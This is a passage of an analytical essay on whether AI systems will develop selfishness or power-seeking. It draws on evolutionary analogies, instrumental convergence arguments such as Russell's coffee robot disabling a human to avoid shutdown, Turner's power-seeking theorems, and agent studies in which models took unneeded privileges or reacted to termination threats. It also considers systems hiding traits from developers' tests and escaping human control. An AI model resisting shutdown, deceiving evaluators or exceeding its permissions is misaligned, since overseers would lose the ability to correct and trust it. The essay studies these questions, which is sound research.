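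The most important difference is whether anyone chooses who reproduces. A dog breeder who lets only the gentlest puppies grow up to breed meets all three of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, and the result is gentler dogs. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using a broad definition of natural selection, which includes such breeding, to show that AI systems will undergo it. He then predicts that they will be selfish, but Boudry and Friederich think we should expect selfishness only from blind selection, where nobody chooses. They call AI systems domesticated as long as people control which ones developers copy and release.

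Developers can select against a trait, as breeders do. In the example of systems that are hard to switch off, those systems leave 1.05 times as many successors as the others in each generation. If developers notice and discard 10% of them each time, that figure falls to 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945, and the trait gradually disappears. Discarding about 5% per generation would be enough to stop it from spreading.

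Hendrycks anticipated this kind of objection. He argues that competition largely determines what developers choose, so calling their choices artificial selection makes little difference. If a careful developer discards a ruthless but profitable system, a rival may sell one like it. People may also come to depend on a system before they discover what is wrong with it. Hendrycks is right that the label doesn't matter, but we still need to know which traits competition will favour. Boudry and Friederich can reply that competition among guide dog breeders doesn't produce vicious dogs.

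### The Russian foxes

The Soviet tame-fox experiment shows that breeders can select for docility even when very few animals reproduce. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) describes how the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from fur farms. He bred those that showed the least fear when someone put a hand into their cage. According to *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL*, the researchers first excluded fearful and aggressive foxes and later selected for friendliness.

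*Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* reports that only about 5% of males and 20% of females bred in each generation, and *Human Social Evolution* gives a roughly consistent overall figure of about 10%. Selection among males was harsher than in most wild populations, yet the foxes became friendlier. *Fear and Foxes* notes that some were significantly tamer by the sixth generation. Foxes of the tame line now seek contact with people and play with them much as puppies do.

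Lord and colleagues point out that the foxes' ancestors had lived on Canadian farms since the 1880s, mainly on Prince Edward Island, though people often tell this story as if ten generations had turned wild animals into pets. Experts at the time thought docile foxes bred better, and the island's foxes were unusually friendly. A promoter of the fur trade supplied 65 pairs to start fox farming in Russia in 1928. Belyaev later chose exceptionally calm animals from their descendants. When he tried a similar experiment with wild river otters, few bred in captivity and he gave up.

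Lord and colleagues doubt that selection for tameness caused the foxes' floppy ears and white patches, but they accept that the selected foxes have heritable differences in social development. The experiment therefore still supports Boudry and Friederich on the main point, that fierce competition can favour docility if someone rewards it. But it is weaker evidence about how fast this can happen, because the breeders had plenty of docile foxes to select from at the start.

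Domesticated animals may also make breeding for docility look easier than it is. *Defining the domestication syndrome* defends the idea that domesticated species share a small core of traits. Lord, Larson and Karlsson reply in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* (2020) that tameness is the only trait these species all clearly share, and that they share it because people define domestication by it. Species that nobody managed to tame, such as Belyaev's otters, aren't counted as domesticated, so the tameness of domesticated animals is little evidence of how often attempts to breed tame animals succeed.

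### What breeders get without asking for it

The researchers selected for how foxes behaved towards people, not towards other foxes. Domestication often leaves an animal's basic motives intact, so an animal can be harmless to its keepers and still compete for rank with its own kind. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* explains that domestication tends to change how readily an animal does something, while the underlying behaviour remains. When researchers bred junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, to be less afraid of people, the birds became calmer and more tolerant of each other but were still as strongly motivated to perch and bathe in dust. People had kept chickens for thousands of years before Schjelderup-Ebbe first described the pecking order in his hens.

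Breeders can make this competition worse by accident. The most productive hen in a crowded cage may lay well because she keeps the others from the food, so breeding from the best layers may mean selecting for aggression. In an experiment reported in 1996, the geneticist William Muir avoided this problem by housing each family of hens together in a cage and selecting or rejecting the family as a whole. Selecting this way reduced annual deaths in the cages from 68% in the second generation to about 9% in the fourth.

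Accidental selection can also favour docility. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* describes the theory that early farmers made their herds tamer by killing dangerous males, without meaning to change later generations. Boudry and Friederich make a related point about modern AI systems, whose inner workings even their developers poorly understand. For most of history, breeders knew nothing about DNA and still produced gentle dogs, but they also produced potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous.

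Breeders' ignorance is a more serious problem if the system knows what they are looking for. Darwin wrote that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", and a fox that looks friendly when someone reaches into its cage almost certainly is. An AI system that understood the test might only pretend to be friendly. Suppose again that developers discard 10% of the systems that are hard to switch off, but that three-quarters of these systems learn to hide the trait. The developers now catch only 2.5% of them, so systems with the trait leave 1.05 × 0.975 = 1.02 times as many successors as the others, and the trait spreads.

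Boudry and Friederich reply that the argument is circular, because a system would have no reason to hide its selfishness unless it was already selfish. This is a good reply to anyone who uses deception to explain how selfishness begins. It is weaker if a little selfishness arises some other way, perhaps by accident, and deception only protects it. They also say nobody has given a compelling reason to expect selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and acting against it. Whether developers would notice depends on how good their tests are, which an analogy with foxes can't show.

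Breeders may also want aggression. Boudry and Friederich mention fighting dogs, some of which are dangerous even to their owners, and armies that might select AI systems for being lethal. Belyaev's institute bred a second line of foxes for aggression, and *Fear and Foxes* suggests that these animals may show how quickly selection can undo tameness. When people control breeding, a population's character depends on what they want, so their control does not guarantee safety.

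### What markets reward

Hendrycks thinks competition between AI developers will reward ruthlessness. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation and nuclear power both became safer while companies competed. Airlines advertise their safety records because passengers avoid airlines that crash. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed failures in the airline's security, and the resulting settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has become one of the safest sources of energy per unit produced, although early critics expected competition to lower safety standards.

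They acknowledge that AI has far more uses than a reactor, and so more ways to go wrong, and that engineers understand it less well. But they see no reason why either difference should favour selfishness in particular. They don't discuss another difference between AI and aviation. Passengers die in plane crashes, so they have a strong reason to insist on safety. If an AI system makes its owner rich by cheating strangers, the owner has less reason to replace it. The market then rewards the trait that Hendrycks fears, unless laws make the owner pay for the harm. Regulation also helped make flying safer, so the airline example doesn't show that competition alone would have been enough.

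### If the systems escape

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if people lost control of AI reproduction, selection over many generations could produce systems that strove for dominance and resisted being switched off. Animals go feral when they escape from their breeders and choose their own mates, and AI systems would do something similar if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money. The copies would also have to vary. Most computer viruses hardly evolve because they copy themselves without any source of new variation.

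The computer scientist Pedro Domingos imagined an extreme version, in which an army walls off a huge park and lets millions of robots fight for control of the factory inside. The winners use the factory to build their offspring. These robots would meet most of the conditions that favour dominance in animals, because a few of them could control a valuable resource and none could leave. Their origin in a factory would not protect us, because whether they want to dominate would depend on how they compete and reproduce.

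Boudry and Friederich find it plausible that very intelligent systems would avoid blind evolution, even outside human control, because they would plan their own development. This is only partly reassuring, since selection between systems can be blind even when each system has foresight. Suppose that a thousand systems each plan their successors carefully, and ten of them plan to make as many copies as possible. Those ten will soon have more descendants than all the others together, although nobody has chosen this outcome for the population as a whole. To prevent it, the systems would have to agree on a common plan and enforce it.

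### Do drives require self-maintenance?

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen thinks present AI systems lack something more basic than a history of competition. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) starts from the idea that living things continually produce and repair their own parts, which biologists call autopoiesis. A living thing that stops doing this dies, so some conditions are good for it and others bad. Natural selection favoured organisms that responded to the difference before bad conditions killed them. For example, an animal that spits out a bitter berry avoids the poison without having to know about it. Heylighen believes all drives developed this way, and that the drive to dominate arose among organisms that had to compete for what they needed.

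AI systems do not maintain themselves. Data centre staff supply the electricity and replace broken parts, and the systems stop if the power fails. They produce answers for people, and their goals come from people. Heylighen concludes that AI systems have no drive of their own to survive or dominate. Since developers select systems for being useful, he thinks they are more likely to be submissive than dominant, to the point of flattering users who need correcting.

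Heylighen cites Boudry and Friederich in support, but his conclusion is stronger than theirs. They claim only that nobody has yet made a convincing case for selfish AI, and they warn about systems that escape human control. A program that copied itself from computer to computer and evolved to avoid deletion would behave as if it had a drive to survive, even though people would still supply the electricity and repair the machines. If Heylighen replied that such a program maintains itself, he would be conceding that software could acquire self-maintenance. He accepts that researchers may one day simulate self-maintaining systems in computers.

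Self-maintenance is also not enough to produce a wish to dominate. Bacteria and oak trees maintain themselves, and neither seeks rank. If Heylighen is right, a mind needs self-maintenance to have any drives of its own, but whether those drives include a wish to dominate depends on the social competition in its past.

The most serious objection is that an agent can act as if it had a drive while pursuing someone else's goal. A mercenary may conquer a city only because his employer wants it. An AI system with a demanding task might likewise protect itself and gather resources because it could not finish otherwise. Heylighen replies that no real system could work out which of these steps would help, since the possibilities multiply too fast. Even in chess, about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns give some 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> sequences. He thinks language models avoid this problem by choosing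 steps that seem plausible given human writing, and that exterminating people would not seem plausible.

But people can't examine every possibility either, and they still save money, partly because savings help with problems they haven't foreseen. Gathering resources is a simple rule that an agent can follow without calculating each step's outcome, and human writing is full of advice to do so.

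## Can an agent seek power without any instinct to dominate?

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes attributed to all mankind a "restless desire of power after power, that ceaseth only in death". He wrote that even someone who would be content with moderate power cannot be sure of keeping the means to live well without acquiring more.

Hobbes thought that people attack each other for gain, for safety or for glory, and only glory resembles a dominance motive. He believed that some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires, which forces their more modest neighbours to seek power too. Suppose one of ten landowners enjoys conquest and the others can't tell which one. All ten may build castles, and a visitor who assumed that every castle belonged to a conqueror would overestimate the number of conquerors tenfold.

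### Useful for almost any goal

Omohundro (2008), a computer scientist, made a similar argument about machines, using the example of a chess-playing robot. Without special precautions, he argued, the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He later summarized the reason for resisting shutdown in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). A robot can't play chess while it is off, so a robot with the goal of playing good chess should try to stay on.

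Omohundro called these tendencies drives, and in *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) he compared some of them to human drives. The comparison can mislead, because a hungry man wants food whatever his other goals, while the robot tries to stay on only in order to play chess. If its goal were only for good chess to be played on its board, and a stronger program could take over, it would have a reason to switch itself off.

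Bostrom's 2012 paper, which named the instrumental convergence thesis, lists five things that would help an agent with almost any final goal: staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. An agent that wants to make paperclips, for example, has a reason to keep that goal, because there will probably be fewer paperclips if it comes to want something else.

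### The coffee robot

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces an argument among researchers in the comments on LeCun's Facebook post sharing the 2019 article he wrote with Zador. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off before it gets the coffee, but the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell said that the robot would necessarily press the button, even with no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

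Suppose that delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, that failing is worth 0, and that there is a 1% chance that the human will switch it off. The robot's expected value is 0.99 if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button. Pressing is better however small the chance of being switched off, because the robot values only delivering the coffee.

LeCun replied that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, so people can then turn it off. This is true of errands, but by then the robot has already pressed the button. Many jobs also have no natural end, such as guarding a building or, in another commenter's example, making as much money as possible on the stock market. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that even a limited job may never end for an agent that only wants to be as certain as possible that it has finished, since it can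 always check again.

LeCun's main reply was that nobody competent would give a very powerful machine such a goal without safeguards, just as nobody would build cars without brakes. A simple safeguard in the example is to subtract 2 from the robot's total for harming a human. Pressing the button is then worth −1, so the robot will leave the human alone. But it could still lock the door so that nobody can reach its off switch, which harms no one and brings its expected value back to 1. The designer would therefore have to think of locked doors too.

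Zador doubted that killing people would be the robot's best plan even without a safeguard, because other people might retaliate. If pressing the button carried a 5% chance that they would stop the robot, it would be worth 0.95, less than the 0.99 for leaving the human alone. Russell answered, correctly, that Zador had changed the problem, and that pressing was still the best solution to the original one. Russell had shown that a robot can have a reason to attack someone without any instinct to do so, but Zador was right that the reason may be too weak to act on. If the chance of a shutdown were 10% instead of 1%, though, leaving the human alone would be worth only 0.90, and the robot would press the button despite the risk of retaliation.

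Zador added that an all-powerful robot would not need to kill anyone, since it could put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell found this alarming, because a machine that nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. Such a robot would not rule anyone, but people would still have lost control of it.

They also disagreed about how often people choose bad goals for machines. LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof of his view, since Facebook had given the wrong goal to a system that reached billions of people. The example also supports LeCun's point that designers need a way to correct a goal when problems appear, because Facebook did correct this one. But Facebook's system could not resist the correction, and a more capable agent might have a reason to, though this is disputed. *A Timing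 Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that an agent can be perfectly rational about means without trying to preserve its goals.

Russell proposed that designers stop giving machines fixed goals. A robot that is unsure what people want has a reason to leave things alone when it doesn't know how much people value them. It can also treat someone reaching for its off switch as a sign that it is doing something wrong. If this works, whether a machine resists shutdown depends on how its designer specifies its goal, not just on its having one.

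As a last line of defence, LeCun suggested building machines whose only purpose is to neutralise dangerous ones. He expected the specialised machine to win if both had similar computing resources. Yoshua Bengio took Russell to be objecting that such machines would be armed and might have the wrong goals themselves. LeCun compared them to a police force with authority only over AI systems. But a designer who gave the coffee robot the wrong goal could also give these machines the wrong goal.

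Bengio concluded that the dispute depended on whether people can give machines the right goals. He thought this was a reasonable expectation but not a certainty. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success and that Russell might not be, given what was at stake. He also worried that someone greedy for power might release a dangerous system on purpose. Nobody in the exchange claimed that machines would want to dominate because they were intelligent. Russell's case rested entirely on the instrumental thesis, which an argument against a dominance instinct does not address.

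### Are instrumental goals weak?

LeCun also objected that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones, which would apply to animals and people as well as machines. Otherwise, he asked, why don't non-social animals such as orangutans dominate others?

LeCun told TIME that a drive to dominate would be useless to an orangutan. This overlooks the contests between male orangutans, but his reasoning would fail even if orangutans never fought. If dominating others would not help an orangutan reach its goals, it has no instrumental reason to do so, and its behavior cannot show how strongly such a reason would motivate an animal that had one. To show that, LeCun would need an example of an animal that could clearly get more of what it wanted by dominating others, understood this, and still did not do so.

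The difficult part of seeking power as a means to an end is understanding how it would help. An orangutan may be unable to see that controlling a fig tree this year would bring more figs in ten years. People can plan that far ahead, and their instrumental goals can be very strong. Many spend forty years in jobs they don't enjoy to pay for food, a home and their children's education. An agent that plans well could also have strong instrumental goals, even if such goals are weak in animals that plan poorly.

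LeCun himself relies on instrumental goals elsewhere in the exchange. He says that laws make people adopt goals such as not stealing, because they want to avoid punishment, and he counts this among the ways humanity has long corrected bad goals. Laws would hardly work if instrumental goals were too weak to matter. He also expects machines to be easier to control than people, because their designers can change the built-in goals directly.

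He is right that an instrumental goal should disappear when it stops being useful, whereas a built-in one often persists. People with a fear of heights may tremble behind a thick glass barrier even though they know they can't fall. Similarly, a man with a dominance motive may go on humiliating a rival who can no longer harm him. An agent that wanted power only as a means would have no reason to do this. But while power is useful, the agent may seek it just as hard as someone who enjoys it.

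### Three outcomes and two paths

The coffee robot is one example, with a goal that Russell chose. The instrumental thesis is about many different goals, so we need a way to count them. Suppose an agent has to choose between two paths. The left path leads to outcome A, and the right path leads to a second choice, between outcomes B and C. We know nothing about what the agent wants, so we treat all six possible rankings of the three outcomes as equally likely.

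The agent goes left only if it likes A best, which is true in two of the six rankings. In the other four it likes B or C best and goes right, so the probability that it takes the path with more options is 2/3. It goes right because its favourite outcome is there, not because it values options for their own sake. If the right path led to 99 outcomes instead of two, the probability would be 99%.

Suppose A is shutdown and the other outcomes are things the agent could do if it stayed on. Then most possible agents avoid shutdown. Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a general version of this result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021). They wanted to test LeCun and Zador's suggestion that people who expect machines to seek power are merely projecting human traits onto them.

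Their proof works by swapping the values an agent gives to A and B. An agent that likes A best goes left, and the swap turns it into one that likes B best and goes right. Every agent that goes left therefore has a counterpart that goes right. But agents that like C best go right both before and after the swap, so they have no counterpart on the left, and the majority of agents go right.

The same reasoning works in much larger environments. Turner and colleagues represent an agent's goal as a reward for each possible state of the world. They consider every way of rearranging these rewards among the states. If the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another, at least as many rearrangements favour the first action as favour the second. This holds whatever the initial rewards are, so the result does not require every possible goal to be equally likely.

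They define the power of a position as roughly the average reward that the agent could obtain from there, over many possible goals. Suppose the value of each outcome is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that can reach only one outcome gets 0.5 on average, and an agent that can choose the better of two gets 0.67. The path that leads to more outcomes therefore gives the agent more power, even before we know what it wants. This definition does not refer to other agents.

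Turner and colleagues illustrate the result with Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. When a ghost catches the player, the game ends on a single final screen, but a player who stays alive can reach thousands of other situations. So for most ways of rewarding these situations, the best strategy is to avoid the ghosts. Keeping options open can make an agent careful as well as dangerous. For example, a robot crossing a room with a vase in it should usually avoid breaking the vase straight away, because it can't undo the damage.

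The theorem is about optimal agents, which always find the best strategy for their goal. Real systems rarely do, especially when they can see only part of their surroundings, though Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to carry over. The theorem also requires an environment with a finite number of states and the right kind of symmetry. The result about shutdown further assumes that the agent cares about its average reward in the long run. An agent that cared only about the next moment would ignore the options beyond the first step on each path.

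By "most goals", Turner and colleagues mean most rearrangements of the rewards, each counted equally, but designers don't choose goals at random. If a company trains a thousand robots to like outcome A, all of them will go left, although most possible agents would go right. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good goal, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful ways of seeking power. A machine may also learn a different goal from the one its designers rewarded, and the theorem can't be used to predict which one.

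### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) argues that the instrumental convergence thesis relies on a hasty inference from the claim that power would help most agents to the claim that most of them will try to get it. His objection is that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. For example, he would find it useful to be a billionaire, but he isn't trying to become one, because he values his time more than the money and would probably fail.

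To include such costs in the example of the two paths, suppose again that the value of each outcome is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, but that going right subtracts 0.2 from the value the agent gets. The probability that it goes right falls from 67% to 47%, so most agents now choose the path with fewer options. If going right subtracts 0.4, only 29% choose it. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which defends a form of instrumental convergence, concedes to Gallow that a prediction requires knowing the size of an incentive as well as its direction.

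Some people reply that seeking power would have only small downsides for a superintelligent agent. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so we can't know how large it is without knowing what the agent wants. This is correct for downsides such as embarrassment or a guilty conscience, which may matter to a machine a great deal or not at all. It is less convincing for the chance of failure, which should generally fall as ability rises. If a clever agent has a 90% chance of seizing a factory and a less clever one has a 10% chance, the attempt is more attractive to the clever one even if both want the factory equally.

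Gallow also finds that an agent with randomly chosen desires would be somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, and give it more choices later. He finds no similar tendency towards survival, resources or power as such. A clerk filling in a form with twenty boxes has more choices than a general deciding between war and peace, but the general has more power in the usual sense. An agent with random desires might care as much about the boxes as about the war, which suggests that random desires are a poor model of any agent that people would build.

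In one of his examples, which is close to Russell's, an agent's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Developing advanced technology or hoarding resources would only delay the milk, so the agent has no reason to take over the world. The same kind of errand can still give an agent a reason to disable anyone who might interfere, as it does for the coffee robot, which attacks because a button is at hand and pressing it takes no time.

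Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often confuse. The weakest is that power would help most agents reach their goals. A stronger claim is that most agents are likely to pursue power. The strongest is that they are likely to pursue so much power that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded. Thorstad accepts that money would help him, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. He adds that most people find ruling the world rather unappealing.

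But people avoid robbing banks because they care about other people, and that concern may have evolved through dealings with relatives and partners. A machine would have to acquire that concern in some other way. Unlike Thorstad, Russell's robot has only one goal, fetching coffee, so it has nothing to weigh against it.

Thorstad thinks future systems are unlikely to be so single-minded. An agent that valued green tea slightly too highly would have the wrong goals, but it would not destroy humanity over tea. Its goals would have to be very wrong to cause a catastrophe. Russell imagined a machine that gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that such systems can recognise what people would object to, though what a system writes about an imaginary case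 is weak evidence of what it would do with real power.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad criticised attempts to prove mathematically that artificial agents will seek power. His distinction between the three claims shows the limits of the theorem by Turner and colleagues. The theorem establishes that keeping options open is best for most goals in certain environments, but not how much an agent would sacrifice for more options or that it would take them from others.

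### Options that can't be ranked by power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers a partial defence. He assumes even less than Turner and colleagues about the form of an agent's goals, and defines power as the range of results an agent can bring about, including those it can only make more or less likely. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose it. If a position lets the agent do better whatever its goals are, as extra money might, any agent with goals will choose it, and will accept at least a small loss or risk to reach it.

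This covers several of the goals on Bostrom's list. Survival usually adds options and rarely removes any, because a surviving agent can usually still choose to do nothing, which is all a destroyed agent can do. Free information is similar, because an agent can always ignore what it has learned. But real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others. Someone who becomes prime minister, for example, gains many powers but loses the ability to live a quiet, private life.

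Tarsney proves that in some cases of this kind, nobody can say which option gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goals. Suppose that there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, and the remaining three are then equally likely. Another position lets it choose an outcome to favour, which then has a probability of 1/2, while each of the others has a probability of 1/6. Now consider an agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the rest, and an agent that wants one outcome and doesn't care for the rest. Their chances of being satisfied are:

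| | Dreads one outcome | Wants one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rule one out | 100% | 33% |
| Favour one | 83% | 50% |

Suppose an agent must choose between the power to rule out an outcome and the power to favour one. It should choose the first if it dreads a particular outcome and the second if it wants one. Either way, its choice gives it more power over what it cares about, so predicting that it will seek power does not even indicate which option it will take.

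The prediction becomes more useful when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power includes nearly everything that any other position offers, so the problem of ranking largely disappears. It can also justify a higher cost. In the example of the two paths, suppose that the right path leads to 99 outcomes instead of two. The probabilities that an agent goes right are then:

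| Cost of going right | Two outcomes | 99 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 47% | 79% |
| 0.4 | 29% | 59% |

Most agents would refuse to give up 0.2 when there are two outcomes on the right, but most would give up 0.4 when there are 99. An agent might still refuse if it already expected an outcome it liked, or if the attempt was very dangerous. Tarsney thinks we may be able to predict little about agents in a world like ours, where nobody can hope for anything close to absolute power and seeking power is risky. He also leaves open whether AI systems will have goals that resemble random ones.

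This makes the instrumental thesis depend on circumstances, as the theory of animal hierarchies does. An agent's reason to seek great power depends on whether it can get it, just as a monkey's reason to contest a fruit tree depends on whether it can hold the tree. Thorstad made his remark about world domination as someone with no chance of achieving it. Some of the few people who have come close to absolute power within a country have found it appealing, although they may have been unusually fond of power to begin with.

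### Too many possibilities to plan for

Heylighen bases his objection to the instrumental thesis on the frame problem, the difficulty of deciding which of countless facts are relevant to an action. A paperclip-making agent that wanted to remove every obstacle would have to consider termites, rust, earthquakes, computer viruses, sunspots and every human being. Its solutions would also interfere with one another. If it replaced wooden parts with metal ones to avoid termites, it would have more trouble with rust.

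The objection works against the theorem's optimal agents, since no real system can calculate the best strategy for a whole planet. It is weaker against an agent that simply gathers resources, as people do when they save for emergencies. Hobbes's moderate man likewise seeks more power because he cannot foresee who will threaten him.

Heylighen also argues that successful minds don't pursue a single goal. Animals and people have many values, which often conflict and limit one another, and language models pick up a similar mixture from human writing. He thinks that forcing a system to maximise one thing would make it less flexible and therefore less intelligent. This agrees with Thorstad's point that an agent's other values can outweigh its reasons to seek power. But having many values doesn't rule out serious conflict. Someone who loves his family, his country and his religion may go to war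 for all three, and power would help him protect each of them.

### From power to dominance

An agent can gain power without reducing anyone else's. A person who learns to read, for example, gains abilities without taking any from others. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so obliging that if any one of them suggested something else, the others would agree. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the pizza without dominating the others.

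People or machines compete for power when they want incompatible things and will not give way. Suppose two delivery robots serve different floors of a building and share a charging point. Each robot's only goal is to make its own deliveries. There is often not enough time to charge both, and each can unplug the other. Each robot therefore has a reason to control the charging point to secure its own electricity.

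The conflict needs all of these conditions. If both robots cared about the total number of deliveries, they would let the more urgently needed one charge first. If there were plenty of electricity for both, neither would gain by unplugging the other. And if neither could interfere with the other, they might race to the charging point, but they could not control what happened afterwards. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking agents will take power from others, and Tarsney also leaves this question open.

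Even when all the conditions hold, an agent may have better options than dominating its rival. The robots could take turns, which would save the time they spend fighting. A much stronger agent might destroy its rivals or drive them away, as the Ngogo chimpanzees did with their neighbours. Obedience is useful only to an agent that needs something from those who obey, such as their labour, and cannot get it more easily by paying them.

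Hobbes thought people could escape conflict because they are roughly equal in strength. Even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or with the help of others, so nobody is safe and everyone has a reason to accept a government that keeps the peace. LeCun suggested something similar about machines when he pointed out that a virus can kill a person despite being far less intelligent. As long as people can threaten a machine in this way, it has a reason to reach an agreement with them. An agent close to absolute power would have much less reason to do so.

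If the robots keep competing, they could develop a dominance relationship. Suppose one is heavier and wins most of the shoving matches. The lighter robot loses time whenever it resists, so it learns to wait until the other has finished. The same robot now wins repeatedly and the other yields by default, which is all that Drews's definition requires. Yet neither robot has a dominance motive. If the building's manager installed another charging point, a robot seeking only electricity would leave its rival alone, while one with a dominance motive might follow its rival there and push it away again.

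## What does the behaviour of present AI systems show?

Most of today's most capable AI systems are language models, programs that learn to produce text from an enormous amount of human writing. Developers then train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks, rather than building in a single goal such as fetching coffee. Many now work as agents, which can also take actions such as running commands on a computer. Natural selection did not produce these systems, but it did produce the people whose writing they learned from. We therefore can't predict how these systems will behave from LeCun and Zador's point that machines never went through natural selection.

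### What training could add or remove

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in billions of texts. These include histories of conquest and science fiction in which machines turn on their makers, as well as sermons on humility and arguments against tyranny. A model that predicts all of them well can imitate both tyrants and their critics.

Heylighen thinks that models absorb human values along with human knowledge. People can't list all their values, let alone program them into a machine, but their values affect what they write, so a model can learn them from the text. He calls these values acquired preferences and does not count them as the model's own goals, since its goals still come from the people who use it.

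However, if models absorb values from human writing, they could also absorb a desire for power. Heylighen himself describes history as full of wars, coups and struggles for the top position. People learn many of their values from others and still act on them, so a preference that a model learned from people could also influence its behaviour. Heylighen's claim that models have no goals of their own is easier to test, because it implies that any power-seeking should depend on the task or role someone has given the model.

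In a later stage, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds they prefer more common. Few people like a machine that bullies them, so this should remove much domineering talk, though it might leave other behaviour unchanged. Developers also train agents on tasks such as repairing software, where an automatic test decides whether the agent has succeeded. This training rewards any behaviour that helps the agent pass the test. If taking extra permissions often helps, agents will do it more, and might eventually do it even when it is useless. Something similar seems to have happened in evolution, where high rank was useful to animals and they came to want it. A dominance motive could therefore arise in training without any competition between animals, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

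### Three possible explanations

When a model seeks power or behaves in a domineering way, there are at least three possible explanations, and each predicts something different:

- Imitation of human text: the model does what a person or a fictional machine might do in its position. Its behaviour should then change with the role and the wording, even if the incentives stay the same.
- Means to an assigned task: the model seeks power because it helps with the job. The behaviour should become more common when there is no other way to succeed, and disappear when power is useless.
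- A stable motive: the model seeks power for its own sake. The behaviour should persist across many roles and tasks, even when power contributes nothing to the task or has a cost.

Researchers can test for imitation by changing only a label. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026), for instance, examines whether agents favour their own group, and how this changes when the researchers describe the others as humans instead of agents. Some behaviour that looks like power-seeking may also simply be a mistake by the model.

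### Asking models whether they want power

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, used language models to write 154 sets of test questions. Some asked whether a model would like more resources or would object to a shutdown. Larger models more often expressed a desire to acquire resources and preserve their goals. Since larger models are generally more capable, this looked like support for the universal thesis. Models with more training on human feedback also expressed a stronger desire to avoid shutdown.

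But the same researchers found that larger models more often repeated the opinions of the person asking, so the models' answers were not a reliable guide to any fixed wish. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) treats a stated wish for power, like an interest in science, as a trait that instructions can strengthen or weaken. One instruction tells the model to answer as someone who wants as much power as possible, and another as someone who values humility and distrusts power. If a model can follow both, its answer without either instruction shows which character it plays by default. This supports the view that the stated wish is imitation, but it gives little evidence of what the model would do if it could actually gain power.

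### Agents that run a computer

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, studied models' actions instead of their answers to questions. They gave seven models the job of a system administrator, who maintains a computer and controls who can use it. In each run, an agent worked through ten tasks on an isolated Linux system. One task was to create an account that could only read certain files. An agent that also gave itself unlimited access it didn't need would count as seeking power.

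The agents completed 2,800 tasks, none of which asked them to seek power. A language model serving as a judge flagged 51 of the runs for power-seeking, and human reviewers rejected 11 of those flags, which left 40 cases, or 1.4%. The corrected rate ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. To check that the judge could recognise power-seeking, the researchers also told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire privileges and ignore signals to stop. The judge flagged all 40 runs in that test.

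In some runs, the researchers warned the agent that they would terminate it if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests. A stable motive for self-preservation should have made power-seeking more common in these runs. But the judge flagged 7 of 700 tasks with this threat alone and 14 of 700 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers also warned that they would check for cheating, the judge flagged 15 tasks both with and without the threat.

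Claude Opus 4.6 did respond to the threat. When its pass rate was just below 70%, it went back to repair earlier failures and wrote that it was doing so to get above the threshold. Azarm and colleagues describe this as self-preservation. But an employer would also want failed work repaired, so it's hard to tell whether the agent was protecting itself or doing its job.

Some of the other cases look more like confusion. After finishing a task, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes started on the next one in the queue before receiving instructions, and guessed what it involved. Confusion might also help explain why power-seeking was more common in long tasks (8.7% in tasks of 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% in tasks of five or fewer). An agent in a long task may be stuck and so have more reason to exceed its permissions, but it also has more opportunities to make mistakes.

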